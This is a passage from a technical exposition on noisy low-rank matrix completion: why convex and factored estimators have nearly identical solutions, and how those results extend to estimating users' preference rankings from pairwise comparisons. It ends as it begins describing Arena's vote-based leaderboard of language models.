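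This result does not connect the factored method to the convex one either. The extra term, $\lVert U^\top U-V^\top V\rVert_F^2$, balances the two factors but does not penalise the nuclear norm, so the two objectives generally have different minima when the answers are noisy. For real answers, the convex estimator had error bounds and the factored method was faster, but no theorem showed that their solutions agree.

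## Sparse noisy entries: why the two solutions stay close

If a loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, it has a single minimum, and any point with a very small gradient lies close to that minimum. When data are missing, the loss no longer curves this way, even if we consider only low-rank directions.

Suppose an analyst wants to recover an $n\times n$ matrix $M^*$ but sees only some of its cells. Let $\Omega$ be the set of observed cells and $Y_{ij}$ the value seen in each. The squared-error loss is

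$$L(M)=\frac12\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(M_{ij}-Y_{ij})^2,$$

and its curvature in the direction of a matrix $H$ is the sum of $H_{ij}^2$ over the observed cells. Let $H$ have one non-zero entry, in an unobserved cell. Its rank is 1 and the sum is zero, so adding any multiple of $H$ to $M$ leaves the loss unchanged. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a fifth of its cells observed has about 800,000 such directions.

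Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, credit this example to Candès and Plan. They define a spikiness ratio, which for a square matrix is $n$ times the largest entry divided by $\lVert H\rVert_F$. The ratio is 1 if all entries are equal and $n$ if only one is non-zero. As in the proof for preference tables, the loss does curve upwards in directions that are nearly low-rank and not too spiky, so their estimator also limits the size of the entries.

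### The tangent space and incoherence

A proof about the factored problem can make do with curvature in fewer directions. If we change the factors of $M = UV^\top$ slightly, to $U+\varepsilon B$ and $V+\varepsilon A$, the product changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(UA^\top + BV^\top)+\varepsilon^2BA^\top.$$

The tangent space $T$ at $M$ is the set of all matrices of the form $UA^\top+BV^\top$. It contains the first-order changes to $M$ that small adjustments to the factors can produce. In a table of preferences, $BV^\top$ changes how users weigh the existing features, and $UA^\top$ changes the items' features while the users' weights stay the same. A new feature with a new set of weights lies outside $T$. For $n=1{,}000$ and rank 5, $T$ has 9,975 dimensions, compared with a million for the space of all $n\times n$ matrices.

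For example, at the matrix diag(2, 0), $T$ consists of the 2 × 2 matrices with a zero in the bottom right corner. $T$ still includes a matrix whose only non-zero entry is in the top left corner, so the loss would be flat in a tangent direction if that entry were unobserved. This happens because diag(2, 0) has only one non-zero entry.

Incoherence excludes such cases. Let the columns of $\bar U$ and $\bar V$ be the unit-length left and right singular vectors of $M$. The squared lengths of the $n$ rows of $\bar U$ sum to the rank $r$, so their average is $r/n$. A matrix is $\mu$-incoherent if no row of $\bar U$ or $\bar V$ has a squared length above $\mu r/n$. The smallest possible $\mu$ is 1, which occurs when all these rows have the same length. A matrix with one non-zero entry has $\mu=n$.

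If $a$ and $b$ are the squared lengths of row $i$ of $\bar U$ and row $j$ of $\bar V$, the entry of any $H$ in $T$ at cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

$$H_{ij}^2 \ \le\ (a+b-ab)\,\lVert H\rVert_F^2 \ \le\ \frac{2\mu r}{n}\lVert H\rVert_F^2 .$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $r=5$ and $\mu=1$, no single cell of a tangent direction can account for more than 1% of its sum of squares. Every tangent direction therefore spreads over at least 100 cells, so random sampling is unlikely to miss it. Small changes to the factors cannot produce a matrix with only one nonzero cell.

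### Noisy matrix completion

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2019) use this idea in *Noisy Matrix Completion* to show that the convex and factored problems have almost the same solution. In their model, the analyst observes each cell of $M^*$ independently with probability $p$. Each observed value is the true entry plus independent noise with mean zero, typical size $\nu$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. This is simpler than preference data because each observation is a number from one cell rather than a win or loss between two items.

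The convex problem minimises $L(M)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_*$, and the factored problem is its usual counterpart with $r$ columns in each factor, where $r$ is the true rank. The penalty is

$$\lambda = C\nu\sqrt{np}$$

for a large enough constant $C$. At the true matrix, the gradient of the loss consists only of noise, and its largest singular value is of order $\nu\sqrt{np}$. A penalty well above this level stops the fit from treating noise as an extra pattern.

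Let $s_1\ge\dots\ge s_r$ be the non-zero singular values of $M^*$, and let $\gamma=s_1/s_r$ be its condition number. The theorem assumes that

$$n^2p \ \ge\ C\gamma^4\mu^2r^2\,n\log^3 n
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\nu\sqrt{\frac np}\ \le\ \frac{c\,s_r}{\sqrt{\gamma^4\mu r\log n}} .$$

For a fixed rank, condition number and incoherence, the left-hand condition requires the expected number of observed cells to be only slightly more than order $n$. The noise condition requires the weakest pattern in $M^*$ to stand out from the noise, but the noise in a single cell can still be much larger than the largest entry of $M^*$.

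Before proving anything, the researchers compared the two solutions numerically. They generated matrices with $n=1{,}000$ and $r=5$, observed 20% of the cells and set $\lambda=5\nu\sqrt{np}$. They solved the convex problem with a proximal gradient method, the standard solver, and the factored problem with gradient descent. The distance between the solutions, averaged over 20 trials at each noise level, was typically below $10^{-7}\lVert M^*\rVert_F$.

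The two solutions are much closer to each other than to the true matrix $M^*$. In this experiment, all non-zero singular values of $M^*$ were 1, and a typical entry was about 0.0022. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001, the penalty alone lowers each singular value by about $\lambda/p$, or 3.5%, in both solutions.

The experiment is also outside the range of the theorem, so the two solutions agree in practice well beyond the cases the theorem covers. Even with $C=\mu=\gamma=1$, the sample-size condition requires about 8.2 million observed cells, and the matrix has only a million. A rank-5 matrix cannot meet the condition until $n$ reaches about 26,000, even with every cell observed.

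### When factors also solve the convex problem

Let $R$ be the residual matrix, with entries $Y_{ij}-M_{ij}$ in the observed cells and zeros elsewhere. A matrix $M$ solves the convex problem exactly when

$$R=\lambda\,(\bar U\bar V^\top+W),$$

where $W$ is orthogonal to $T$ and has no singular value above 1. Within the tangent space, the data's pull on the existing patterns exactly balances the penalty. Adding a new pattern of size $\varepsilon$ outside the tangent space raises the penalty by $\lambda\varepsilon$. It lowers the loss by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest singular value of $\lambda W$. If that value is below $\lambda$, no new pattern is worth adding.

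For example, suppose $Y$ = diag(3, 0.5) is fully observed and $\lambda=1$. At $M$ = diag(2, 0), the residual is diag(1, 0.5). The part in $T$ matches the penalty, and the part outside $T$ has largest singular value 0.5, below the limit of 1, so $M$ is the convex solution. At $M=0$, the tangent space contains only zero and the residual's largest singular value is 3, which exceeds the limit, so the test fails. The gradient is still zero at the factors $U=V=0$, as in the one-number example.

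Factors with zero gradient satisfy $RV=\lambda U$ and $R^\top U=\lambda V$. Multiplying the first equation by $U^\top$ and the second by $V^\top$ shows that $U^\top U=V^\top V$. So if the factors have full rank, they are singular vectors of $M$ scaled by the square roots of its singular values, up to a common rotation. Substituting this form gives $R\bar V=\lambda\bar U$ and $R^\top\bar U=\lambda\bar V$, which is the part of the convex condition that concerns $T$. The factors therefore solve the convex problem unless the residual outside $T$ is too large.

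### Gradient descent from the true matrix

The remaining step is to find suitable factors. With noiseless data, the obvious candidate for the convex solution is $M^*$ itself. With noise, the solution depends on the random errors in a complicated way and has no known formula. Earlier theory described the steps of particular algorithms but did not directly describe the global minimum of the factored problem.

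Chen, Chi and colleagues therefore use gradient descent on the factored problem as a proof device, starting from the true factors $U^*$ and $V^*$. The argument has four steps.

**Every iterate stays accurate in every row.** The loss has enough curvature in $T$ only if each row of the factors is close to its true value, so an average error bound would not be sufficient. As in the ranking proofs, leave-one-out copies of the run, one for each row and column, provide the row-by-row bound. After allowing for a common rotation, the error in any row is at most of order

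$$\gamma\,\frac{\nu}{s_r}\sqrt{\frac{n\log n}{p}}$$

times the length of the longest true row. For all factors this close to the truth, the sum of $H_{ij}^2$ over the observed cells is at least $p/(32\gamma)$ times its sum over all cells, for every $H$ in $T$. It matters that the bound holds for all these tangent spaces at once, because the iterates, and so their tangent spaces, depend on which cells are observed.

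**The gradient becomes tiny at some point.** With a small enough step size, each step lowers the objective by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gradient. The objective cannot fall below zero, so the gradient cannot stay large forever. The proof uses the iterate with the smallest gradient within $n^{18}$ steps, which is $10^{54}$ steps for $n=1{,}000$. With the objective divided by $p$, as in the proof, this gradient is at most $n^{-5}(\lambda/p)\sqrt{s_r}$.

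**The residual outside the tangent space is below the penalty.** The residual at $M=UV^\top$ can be split into

$$R = p(M^*-M)+D+E,$$

where $E$ is the noise in the observed cells and $D$ is the deviation caused by observing a random set of cells instead of a fraction $p$ of each one. The choice of $\lambda$ and the accuracy of the rows keep the largest singular values of $D$ and $E$ below $\lambda/8$ each. Since $M^*$ has rank $r$, the matrix $pM^*+D+E$ has at most $r$ singular values of $\lambda/4$ or more.

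If the gradient were zero, this matrix would equal $pM+\lambda\bar U\bar V^\top+\lambda W$. The sum of the first two terms has $r$ singular values of at least $\lambda$. These are all of the matrix's large singular values, so every singular value of $\lambda W$ is below $\lambda/4$. If the gradient is tiny but nonzero, this bound rises to $\lambda/2$.

**The convex solution must be nearby.** Let $Z$ be a solution of the convex problem. Moving from $M$ towards $Z$ in a direction outside $T$ costs $\lambda$ per unit of nuclear norm and reduces the loss by at most half as much. Almost all of the difference $Z-M$ must therefore lie in $T$. But in $T$ the loss curves upwards and the gradient is almost zero, so the difference must also be small. The resulting bound is

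$$\lVert Z-UV^\top\rVert_F \ \le\ \frac{C}{n^4}\,\frac{\lambda}{p\,s_r}\,s_1 ,$$

which is negligible next to the estimation error.

### Error rates for the convex solution

Since the two matrices are almost identical, the convex solution inherits the error bounds of the factored one. For a fixed rank, condition number and incoherence, the root-mean-square error per cell and the largest error in any cell are at most of order

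$$\frac{\nu}{\sqrt{np}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{np}} .$$

Here $np$ is the expected number of observations per row. With the experiment's settings, these rates are 0.07 and 0.19 times the noise in one observation, ignoring constant factors. Preference tables previously lacked a guarantee like the entrywise bound.

For random noise, an earlier bound by Candès and Plan, which also covered noise chosen by an adversary, was larger by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n^2p}$, or 447 in this setting. The entrywise result also shows that the limit on entries in Negahban and Wainwright's estimator is unnecessary here. In simulations, the errors with and without the limit were nearly identical.

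The convex solution also has almost exactly rank $r$, although the convex problem does not include the rank as an input. Keeping only its $r$ largest singular values changes it negligibly. The bounds also cover approximate solutions whose objective value is close enough to the minimum, so they apply to the output of standard convex solvers.

The proof probably requires more observations than necessary. The required number grows with $r^2$ and $\gamma^4$, whereas convex methods for noiseless data need a number proportional to $r$ and independent of $\gamma$. The leave-one-out copies also require the noise to be random, and the proof requires $M^*$ to have exactly low rank. Because people have individual quirks, real preferences would at best have approximately low rank.

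Setting the penalty requires an estimate of the noise level $\nu$. *Optimal tuning-free convex relaxation for noisy matrix completion* (Yang and Ma, 2023) avoids this by using the square root of the sum of squared errors as the loss. The noise level then cancels from the gradient at the truth, and a penalty such as $32/\sqrt n$ achieves the same error rates. The proof uses a similar comparison with a factored problem.

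### Starting without knowing the answer

The gradient descent run in the proof is not a usable algorithm because it starts from $U^*$ and $V^*$, which an analyst would not know. It shows that nearly stationary factors exist close to both the truth and the convex solution, but not that gradient descent from another starting point will find them. Chen, Chi and colleagues say that a practical starting point would work but would make the proof longer without improving the error bounds. They used one in their numerical comparison.

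The usual starting point is a spectral estimate. The analyst fills the unobserved cells with zeros, divides the matrix by $p$ and keeps the $r$ largest singular values and their singular vectors. Dividing by $p$ compensates for the missing cells, so the rescaled matrix equals $M^*$ in expectation. This start also avoids stationary points such as $U=V=0$. Other work shows that certain regularised objectives have no bad local minima, so they don't need a good start.

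The main guarantee for gradient descent from a spectral start comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation*. It covers symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, which have the form $M^*=X^*X^{*\top}$, and the paper states that the analysis extends easily to other matrices. The condition number must be bounded, the expected number of observed cells must be at least a multiple of $\mu^3r^3n\log^3n$, and the noise must satisfy a condition similar to the one above. With high probability, the error in the factors after $t$ steps, relative to their size, is then at most

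$$C\rho^t\,\frac{\mu r}{\sqrt{np}}+C'\,\frac{\nu}{s_r}\sqrt{\frac np},\qquad \rho<1 .$$

The $\rho^t$ term is the initial error, which shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The other term comes from the noise and remains however long the algorithm runs. A similar bound holds for every row of the factors, which gives near-optimal entrywise errors for the matrix.

Earlier proofs used a penalty, or a projection after each step, to keep any row from becoming too large. Ma and colleagues show that plain gradient descent keeps the rows small enough without either. In a noiseless test with $n=1{,}000$, rank 10 and 10% of cells observed, it reached a relative error of $10^{-5}$ within about 200 steps. All non-zero eigenvalues were equal in this test. In that case, the theorem guarantees the same reduction after about 710 steps at the largest step size it allows. In further tests, the plain and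 penalised versions began to succeed at almost the same sampling rate, while projection did slightly better.

*Nonconvex Rectangular Matrix Completion via Gradient Descent without $\ell_{2,\infty}$ Regularization* (Chen, Liu and Li, 2019) extends the result to rectangular matrices and reduces the dependence on rank from $r^3$ to $r^2$. Its theorem assumes noiseless data, and the required sampling rate contains a factor of $\gamma^{14}$, which is 16,384 when the condition number $\gamma$ is 2. Both guarantees concern objectives without the nuclear-norm penalty, so neither proves that a practical run of gradient descent ends at the convex solution.

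## Why the logistic likelihood resists the argument, and a least-squares alternative

The matrix-completion proof uses squared error, but the natural loss for wins and losses is the logistic likelihood. Fan and colleagues wanted to use the same proof to bound the error in every user's score for every item. Earlier bounds on average error do not limit the error in each score. One step of the proof fails for the logistic likelihood, so they use squared error to fit choice probabilities rather than scores.

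### The step that fails

With $d_1$ users and $d_2$ items, there are $N = d_2(d_2-1)/2$ pairs of items. Let $M$ be the table of score gaps, with one row per user and one column per pair. Let $y$ be 1 if the user picks the lower-numbered item of a pair and 0 otherwise. In an observed cell, the residual is $y-\sigma(M)$ for the logistic likelihood and the observed value minus $M$ for squared error. The proof requires every singular value of the part of the residual outside the tangent space to be less than $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength.

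With squared error and a fraction $p$ of cells observed, the systematic part of the residual is $p(M^*-M)$. The penalty makes this part about as large as $\lambda$, but it does no harm because it lies almost entirely in the tangent space.

With the logistic likelihood, the systematic part is $p(\sigma(M^*)-\sigma(M))$. For small errors, this is close to $p(M^*-M)$ with each cell multiplied by the curvature $\sigma'(M)$ in that cell. Unless the curvature is the same everywhere, this multiplication moves the matrix out of the tangent space. Fan and colleagues describe the problem as $\sigma(M)$ and $M$ spanning different subspaces. The part outside the tangent space is some fraction of a matrix of size $\lambda$, and the argument doesn't show that this fraction is below one half.

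This blocks the proof, but it does not show that the convex and factored solutions differ. A table with two users and two pairs illustrates the distinction. Suppose the true gaps are

$$M^*=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1. Every cell is observed, the win shares equal the true probabilities, and $\lambda$ is close to zero. The curvatures are 0.197 for the gap of 1, 0.105 for the gaps of 2 and 0.018 for the gap of 4. Solving the factored problem with one column per factor leaves a residual whose part outside the tangent space has size $0.80\lambda$. That is above $\lambda/2$, so the proof's condition fails. But a matrix solves the convex problem as long as this part is at most $\lambda$, so the two solutions are identical. With squared error the outside part would be zero.

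More lopsided gaps can make the convex and factored solutions differ. If the entries are 1, 3, 3 and 9, the outside part grows to about $8\lambda$. The convex solution then has rank 2, so a factored problem with one column cannot reach it. This case is extreme, since a gap of 9 means a win probability of 0.9999, but it suggests that a theorem for the likelihood would have to restrict the size or pattern of the gaps.

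Fan, Ge and Hou (2025) had already noted the difficulty in *Covariates-Adjusted Mixed-Membership Estimation*. One step of their proof connects a convex solution with an approximate factored one, but their model is of network links rather than users' choices.

### Fitting probabilities instead of scores

The remedy is to estimate the table of choice probabilities, $\sigma(M^*)$, and convert it to scores afterwards. Suppose user $u$ compares each pair with probability $p_u$. The procedure has three steps:

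1. Find the table $L$ that minimises
$$\frac12\sum_{\text{answers}}\frac{(y_{uk}-L_{uk})^2}{p_u}+\lambda\lVert L\rVert_* .$$
2. Convert each fitted probability to a score gap, $\hat M_{uk}=\sigma^{-1}(\hat L_{uk})=\log\big(\hat L_{uk}/(1-\hat L_{uk})\big)$.
3. For each user and item, add up the item's gaps over all the others and divide by $d_2$.

Fan and colleagues call this indirect regularisation, because the penalty acts on the probabilities and only indirectly on the scores. Step 1 is noisy matrix completion, where each answer is a probability plus mean-zero noise. The residual is now linear in $L$, so the earlier argument applies, and the convex solution is almost identical to a nearly stationary point of the factored problem.

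The gap between A and C from step 2 need not equal the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. Suppose one user's fitted probabilities are the win rates of the three-item tournament: 0.75 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C. The gaps are then 1.10, 1.10 and 0. Step 3 gives A a score of $(1.10+0)/3=0.37$, B a score of 0 and C a score of −0.37. The gaps between these scores come closest to the fitted gaps in squared error. The maximum-likelihood scores were 0.343, 0 and −0.343.

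### The rank of a table of probabilities

The nuclear norm helps only if the table of probabilities is close to low rank. For small $x$,

$$\sigma(x)\approx\frac12+\frac x4-\frac{x^3}{48}.$$

If the gap table has rank 1, each gap is a number for the user times a number for the pair, $a_ub_k$. Then

$$\sigma(a_ub_k)\approx\frac12+\frac{a_ub_k}{4}-\frac{a_u^3b_k^3}{48}.$$

Each of the three terms is again a number for the user times a number for the pair, so the approximate table has rank 3. If the gap table has two patterns, the rank can be up to 7, because the cube of a sum of two products expands into four products. With three patterns, it can be up to 14.

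The approximation is good at a gap of 1 and poor at a gap of 2, as the third column below shows. The series stops converging when the gap reaches $\pi$. Choosing the coefficients to suit a range of gaps works much better. The cubic in the last column, $\frac12+0.231x-0.0093x^3$, stays within 0.011 of the true probability for every gap up to 3 and also gives rank 3.

| Gap $x$ | Exact $\sigma(x)$ | $\frac12+\frac x4-\frac{x^3}{48}$ | $\frac12+0.231x-0.0093x^3$ |
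|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.614 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.833 | 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.688 | 0.942 |

Fan and colleagues use a general version of this idea, called a sieve approximation, which does not require the scores to have exactly low rank. Each item has $r$ hidden features, and each user's score is a smooth function of those features, which may differ between users. A pair of items then has $2r$ features, and combinations of the same $R$ standard functions of these features, such as polynomials, approximate all users' choice probabilities. The error is at most of order $R^{-s}$, where $s$ is a measure of smoothness divided by $2r$. Smoother preferences and fewer features allow a lower rank for the same error.

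The theorem requires this error to be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{\max(d_1,N)}$. For 1,000 users and 100 items that threshold is 0.014, so even the better cubic would hardly meet this condition. The threshold falls as the table grows, so a larger table needs a larger $R$.

Adding patterns has its own drawback, because the later ones are weak. If the numbers $a_u$ and $b_k$ are spread evenly around zero and the largest gap is 2, the constant pattern in the probability table is more than 100 times as strong as the cubic one. This ratio, the condition number $\gamma$, appears squared in the bound on the largest error.

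### Error bounds and comparisons per user

Let $\bar d=d_1+N$, and let $p$ be the average share of pairs that a user compares. The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, that users' sampling rates differ by at most a constant factor, and that the approximate probability table has rank $R$ and is $\mu$-incoherent. With $\lambda$ a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{\bar d/p}$, the estimated scores satisfy, with high probability,

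$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Theta-\Theta^*\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_1d_2}}\le C\gamma\sqrt{\frac{R\,\bar d}{p\,d_1d_2^2}},\qquad
\max_{u,i}|\hat\Theta_{ui}-\Theta^*_{ui}|\le\frac{C\gamma^2\mu R}{\min(d_1,N)}\sqrt{\frac{\bar d\log\bar d}{p}} .$$

The bounds are easier to read when there are as many users as pairs. If $n=pN$ is the average number of comparisons per user, the root-mean-square error is then at most of order $\gamma\sqrt{R/n}$, and the largest error is at most of order $\gamma^2\mu R\sqrt{\log\bar d/n}$. So if $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $R$ stay moderate, the largest error in the table is not much larger than a typical one. As with a single list, the entrywise bound also ensures that the estimate recovers a user's top $K$ if the gap at the cut-off is large enough.

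The theorem's assumptions also determine how many comparisons each user must make. With as many users as pairs, one of them requires

$$n\ \text{ to be much larger than }\ 2\gamma^4\mu^2R^2(\log\bar d)^2 .$$

This number depends on the number of items only through the logarithm and any growth in $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $R$. Fitting each user separately requires a number of comparisons at least proportional to $d_2$, so the joint fit needs far fewer when there are enough items.

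The saving is hard to see at realistic sizes. For 100 items and 4,950 users, the right-hand side is 169 even when $\gamma$, $\mu$ and $R$ are all 1, and it rises to 1,520 when $R$ is 3, while about 230 random comparisons are enough to connect one user's comparison graph. With 1,000 users, the 169 becomes about 2,200, because the condition is stricter when there are fewer users than pairs.

This is because the method works with a column for every pair of items. With 1,000 users and 100 items, a rank-3 table has 17,850 unknowns if its columns are the 4,950 pairs, but 3,300 if its columns are the items, ignoring redundancies in both cases. The likelihood methods that penalise the score matrix use the fact that a user's score gaps add up. This method uses that fact only in step 3, after the fit.

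### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Nothing in step 1 keeps the entries of $L$ between 0 and 1. If a fitted probability is 1.02, step 2 fails because $\sigma^{-1}(1.02)$ does not exist. The theorem avoids this by assuming bounded scores, which keep the true probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the fitted ones also stay between 0 and 1 once the entrywise error is small enough. The published procedure does not cap the fitted probabilities, so for a finite sample an analyst would have to cap them at, say, 0.01 and 0.99, and the cap would then determine the largest possible gap.

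Even fitted values inside the range can give unstable gaps. A small error in a probability $q$ causes an error about $1/(q(1-q))$ times as large in the gap. The multiplier is 4 at $q=0.5$, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99. Estimating $q$ as 0.99 instead of 0.97 changes the gap from 3.5 to 4.6.

Least squares also uses the answers less efficiently. An answer about a lopsided pair varies less than one about an even pair, so the likelihood gives it more weight, but squared error weights both equally. Suppose an analyst knows a user's gaps up to a common multiplier, and half of the gaps are 1 and half are 3. Least squares then estimates the multiplier with 56% more variance than maximum likelihood. If all the gaps were the same size, the two variances would be equal.

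### Removing the bias with one Newton step

The penalty biases the fitted probabilities towards 0 rather than 1/2. In their simulations, Fan and colleagues set $\lambda=\sqrt{0.5\,\bar d/p}$, which is 39.5 for 780 users, 40 items and half of all pairs observed. If every user were indifferent between all items, the true table would have only one nonzero singular value, 390. The penalty would lower it to about 350, so the fitted probabilities would be 0.45 and the fitted gaps −0.20. Since the table records the chance that the lower-numbered item wins, items at the start of the list would look worse than identical items at the end. Subtracting 1/2 from the answers before the fit would avoid this distortion, but the penalty would still shrink the other patterns.

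To correct the bias, Fan and colleagues return to the log-likelihood and take one Newton step in each cell:

$$\hat M^{\mathrm{NR}}_{uk}=\hat M_{uk}+\frac{\delta_{uk}}{p_u}\,\frac{y_{uk}-\sigma(\hat M_{uk})}{\sigma'(\hat M_{uk})},$$

where $\delta_{uk}$ is 1 if user $u$ compared pair $k$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the penalised estimate is 0.8. The average correction is $(0.731-0.690)/0.214=0.192$, so the corrected estimate averages 0.992. The bias shrinks from 0.2 to 0.008.

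But a single corrected cell is so noisy that it is nearly useless. With $p_u=0.5$, a win moves the estimate from 0.8 to 3.7 and a loss moves it to −5.7. The correction helps only when the noise averages out over many cells.

For the average preference of all users, the method simply averages the corrected gaps for a pair. The result is approximately normal, with variance

$$\frac{1}{d_1^2}\sum_u\frac{\delta_{uk}}{p_u^2\,\sigma(M^*_{uk})\big(1-\sigma(M^*_{uk})\big)} .$$

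The sum includes only direct comparisons of that pair. With 780 users, half of the pairs observed and nearly tied items, the standard error is about 0.10. Because average gaps are additive, comparisons of these two items with the other 38 also contain information about the gap between them. Averaging each item's corrected gaps over all its opponents before taking the difference would reduce the standard error to about 0.023.

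For one user's gap there is nothing to average directly, so the method borrows from other cells through the low rank of $M$:

1. Split the answers at random into two halves and fit the probabilities on each.
2. Correct each fit with a Newton step that uses the other half's answers.
3. Keep only the $q$ largest singular values of each corrected table and their patterns, where $q$ is the rank of the gap table, and average the two tables.

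The variance then has one part from the user's answers about all pairs and another from all users' answers about this pair. For nearly tied items and evenly spread patterns, the variance is about $(4/p)(q/N+q/d_1)$. With 780 users, 780 pairs, $p=0.5$ and $q=2$, this gives a standard error of 0.20. The theory treats $q$ as known, but in the simulations Fan and colleagues estimated it by counting the singular values above 10% of the largest. They split the sample only for the proof, and an unsplit version had similar errors in their tests.

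### From score gaps to rank intervals

An interval for an item's rank follows from intervals for the gaps between its score and the other items' scores. Take 40 items, and suppose the data show that one of them is clearly better than item $i$ and 32 are clearly worse. Item $i$ must then rank between 2 and 8. In general, the best possible rank is one plus the number of clearly better items, and the worst is the total number of items minus the number of clearly worse ones.

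All the gap intervals must hold at the same time, so they must be wider than ordinary 95% intervals. A bootstrap sets the width. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the error by an independent standard normal number, records the largest standardised error over all the gaps, and repeats this many times. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96.

The resulting rank intervals are conservative. Fan and colleagues generated scores with a maximum size of 1.5, used as many users as pairs, let each user compare 80% of all pairs, and repeated each experiment 500 times. The table gives results for a single item, and interval length is the upper end minus the lower end.

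| Items | Average length, all users together | Average length, one user | Coverage, all users | Coverage, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 11.5 | 19.1 | 100% | 99.4% |
| 40 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 100% | 100% |

With 20 items, the largest possible interval length is 19, so an average length of 16.4 for one user excludes very little. The intervals become more informative as the number of items grows, because their length rises more slowly than the range of ranks.

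The theorem behind the bootstrap gives little reassurance at these sizes. It bounds the difference between the nominal and actual error rates by a term of order $\big(\mu^4q^4(\log(\bar dd_2))^5/(p\bar d)\big)^{1/4}$, where $\mu$ is now the incoherence of the gap table. For 780 users, 40 items and $p=0.5$, this term is about 3.8 even with $\mu=q=1$, but two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

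### A test with scores from video viewing

For a more realistic pattern of preferences, Fan and colleagues used data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The full dataset records how long each of 1,411 users watched each of 3,327 videos, with no missing entries. Dividing the time watched by the video's length gives a watch ratio. The researchers sorted these ratios into 14 bands, scored 0 to 13, with the top band for ratios above 2. They then drew 780 users and 40 videos at random, centred each user's scores and treated the centred scores as the true preferences.

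The experiment simulated the choices. For each user, it included each of the 780 pairs with probability 0.5 and drew the winner from the Bradley-Terry model, so it cannot show whether real viewers choose as the model assumes. It improves on the synthetic tests because nobody built a low-rank structure into the scores.

The data are also not sparse. Each user makes about 390 comparisons to determine 39 free scores, and all users together make more than 300,000. About 72 random comparisons are enough to connect a graph of 40 items, so every user could be fitted separately. Yet even this many comparisons are too few for the theorem's assumptions. The condition on $n$ requires far more than 108 comparisons per user if $\gamma=\mu=R=1$, and far more than 970 if $R=3$, although only 780 distinct pairs exist.

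Fan and colleagues report the intervals for the five highest and five lowest videos in the average ranking, together with those of one randomly chosen user, User 11. Six of the ten are:

| Video | True average rank | Interval | True rank for User 11 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 | 1–1 | 1 | 1–8 |
| 22 | 4 | 2–8 | 5–9 | 1–8 |
| 33 | 5 | 2–7 | 13–14 | 2–20 |
| 6 | 36 | 36–37 | 37–39 | 32–37 |
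| 18 | 37 | 36–38 | 33 | 34–38 |
| 29 | 38 | 37–39 | 40 | 39–40 |

Where the true rank is given as a range, User 11 gave several videos the same score. For the average ranking, all ten intervals contain the true rank and none is longer than six places. User 11's intervals are wider at the top of the list but still narrow at the bottom.

The September 2025 version of the paper states that the individual intervals also cover the true ranks, but one of the ten does not. Video 18 ranks 33rd for User 11, and its interval runs from 34 to 38. For videos 22 and 6, the interval contains only part of the range of tied ranks. The 95% level applies to all 40 videos at once, so a single miss means this set of intervals has failed. That should happen in up to 5% of repetitions, so one user in one simulation cannot show whether the method covers less often than 95% of the time.

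The scale of the scores may have made the task harder for the method. The paper describes centring the scores but not rescaling them. If the researchers did not rescale them, a difference of five bands gives a choice probability of 0.993 and a difference of ten gives 0.99995. Least squares discards the most information in these cells, and the inverse of $\sigma$ is least stable there.

The experiments show that the least-squares method can produce usable intervals. None of them includes a fit by penalised likelihood, so they do not show whether least squares is more or less accurate than the likelihood it replaces.

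### Analysing the likelihood without the convex problem

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to prove directly that gradient descent on the factored likelihood works, without comparing it to a convex solution. *Convexity in Disguise* (Cui and Xu, 2026) does this for a broad class of losses. Its method minimises $L(UV^\top)$ with no penalty, and its bounds cover noisy data.

The objective is flat in some directions even at the true factors, because rotated factors give the same table. Cui and Xu address this first for symmetric tables $ZZ^\top$. Before each step, their proof rotates $Z$ to bring it as close as possible to the true factor $Z^*$, which makes the matrix $Z^{*\top}Z$ symmetric. The proof then adds a term to the objective that penalises any asymmetry in this matrix. At the rotated factor the term and its gradient are both zero, so the gradient step is unchanged. But the term curves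 upwards in the directions where the original objective was flat. Near the truth, the steps therefore behave like gradient descent on a strongly convex function, one whose curvature is above a fixed positive level in every direction. The term is used only in the proof, since computing it would require knowing $Z^*$.

For tables that are not symmetric, the alignment can stretch the factors as well as rotate them, and the starting point must also be balanced between $U$ and $V$. The error in the factors after $t$ steps is then at most

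$$\rho^t\times(\text{bound on the initial error})+C\times(\text{noise}),\qquad \rho<1 .$$

The loss must have curvature between two positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the tangent directions, but only near the true table. For a fully observed table of wins and losses with gaps of at most 2, the logistic loss has $\alpha\approx0.105$ and $\beta=0.25$. If the true table's singular values are all equal, the theorem's step size gives $\rho\approx0.993$, so the initial error halves about every 94 steps. Under further conditions, a similar bound holds for every row of the factors.

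The guarantee requires a starting point close to the truth, and finding one is a separate problem for each model. Cui and Xu also leave out the nuclear-norm penalty, so their theorems do not establish that the convex and factored forms of the penalised likelihood have nearly the same solution.

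## Ranking language models task by task from few votes

Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models by visitors' votes. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Only votes made before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard.

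### From votes to a leaderboard

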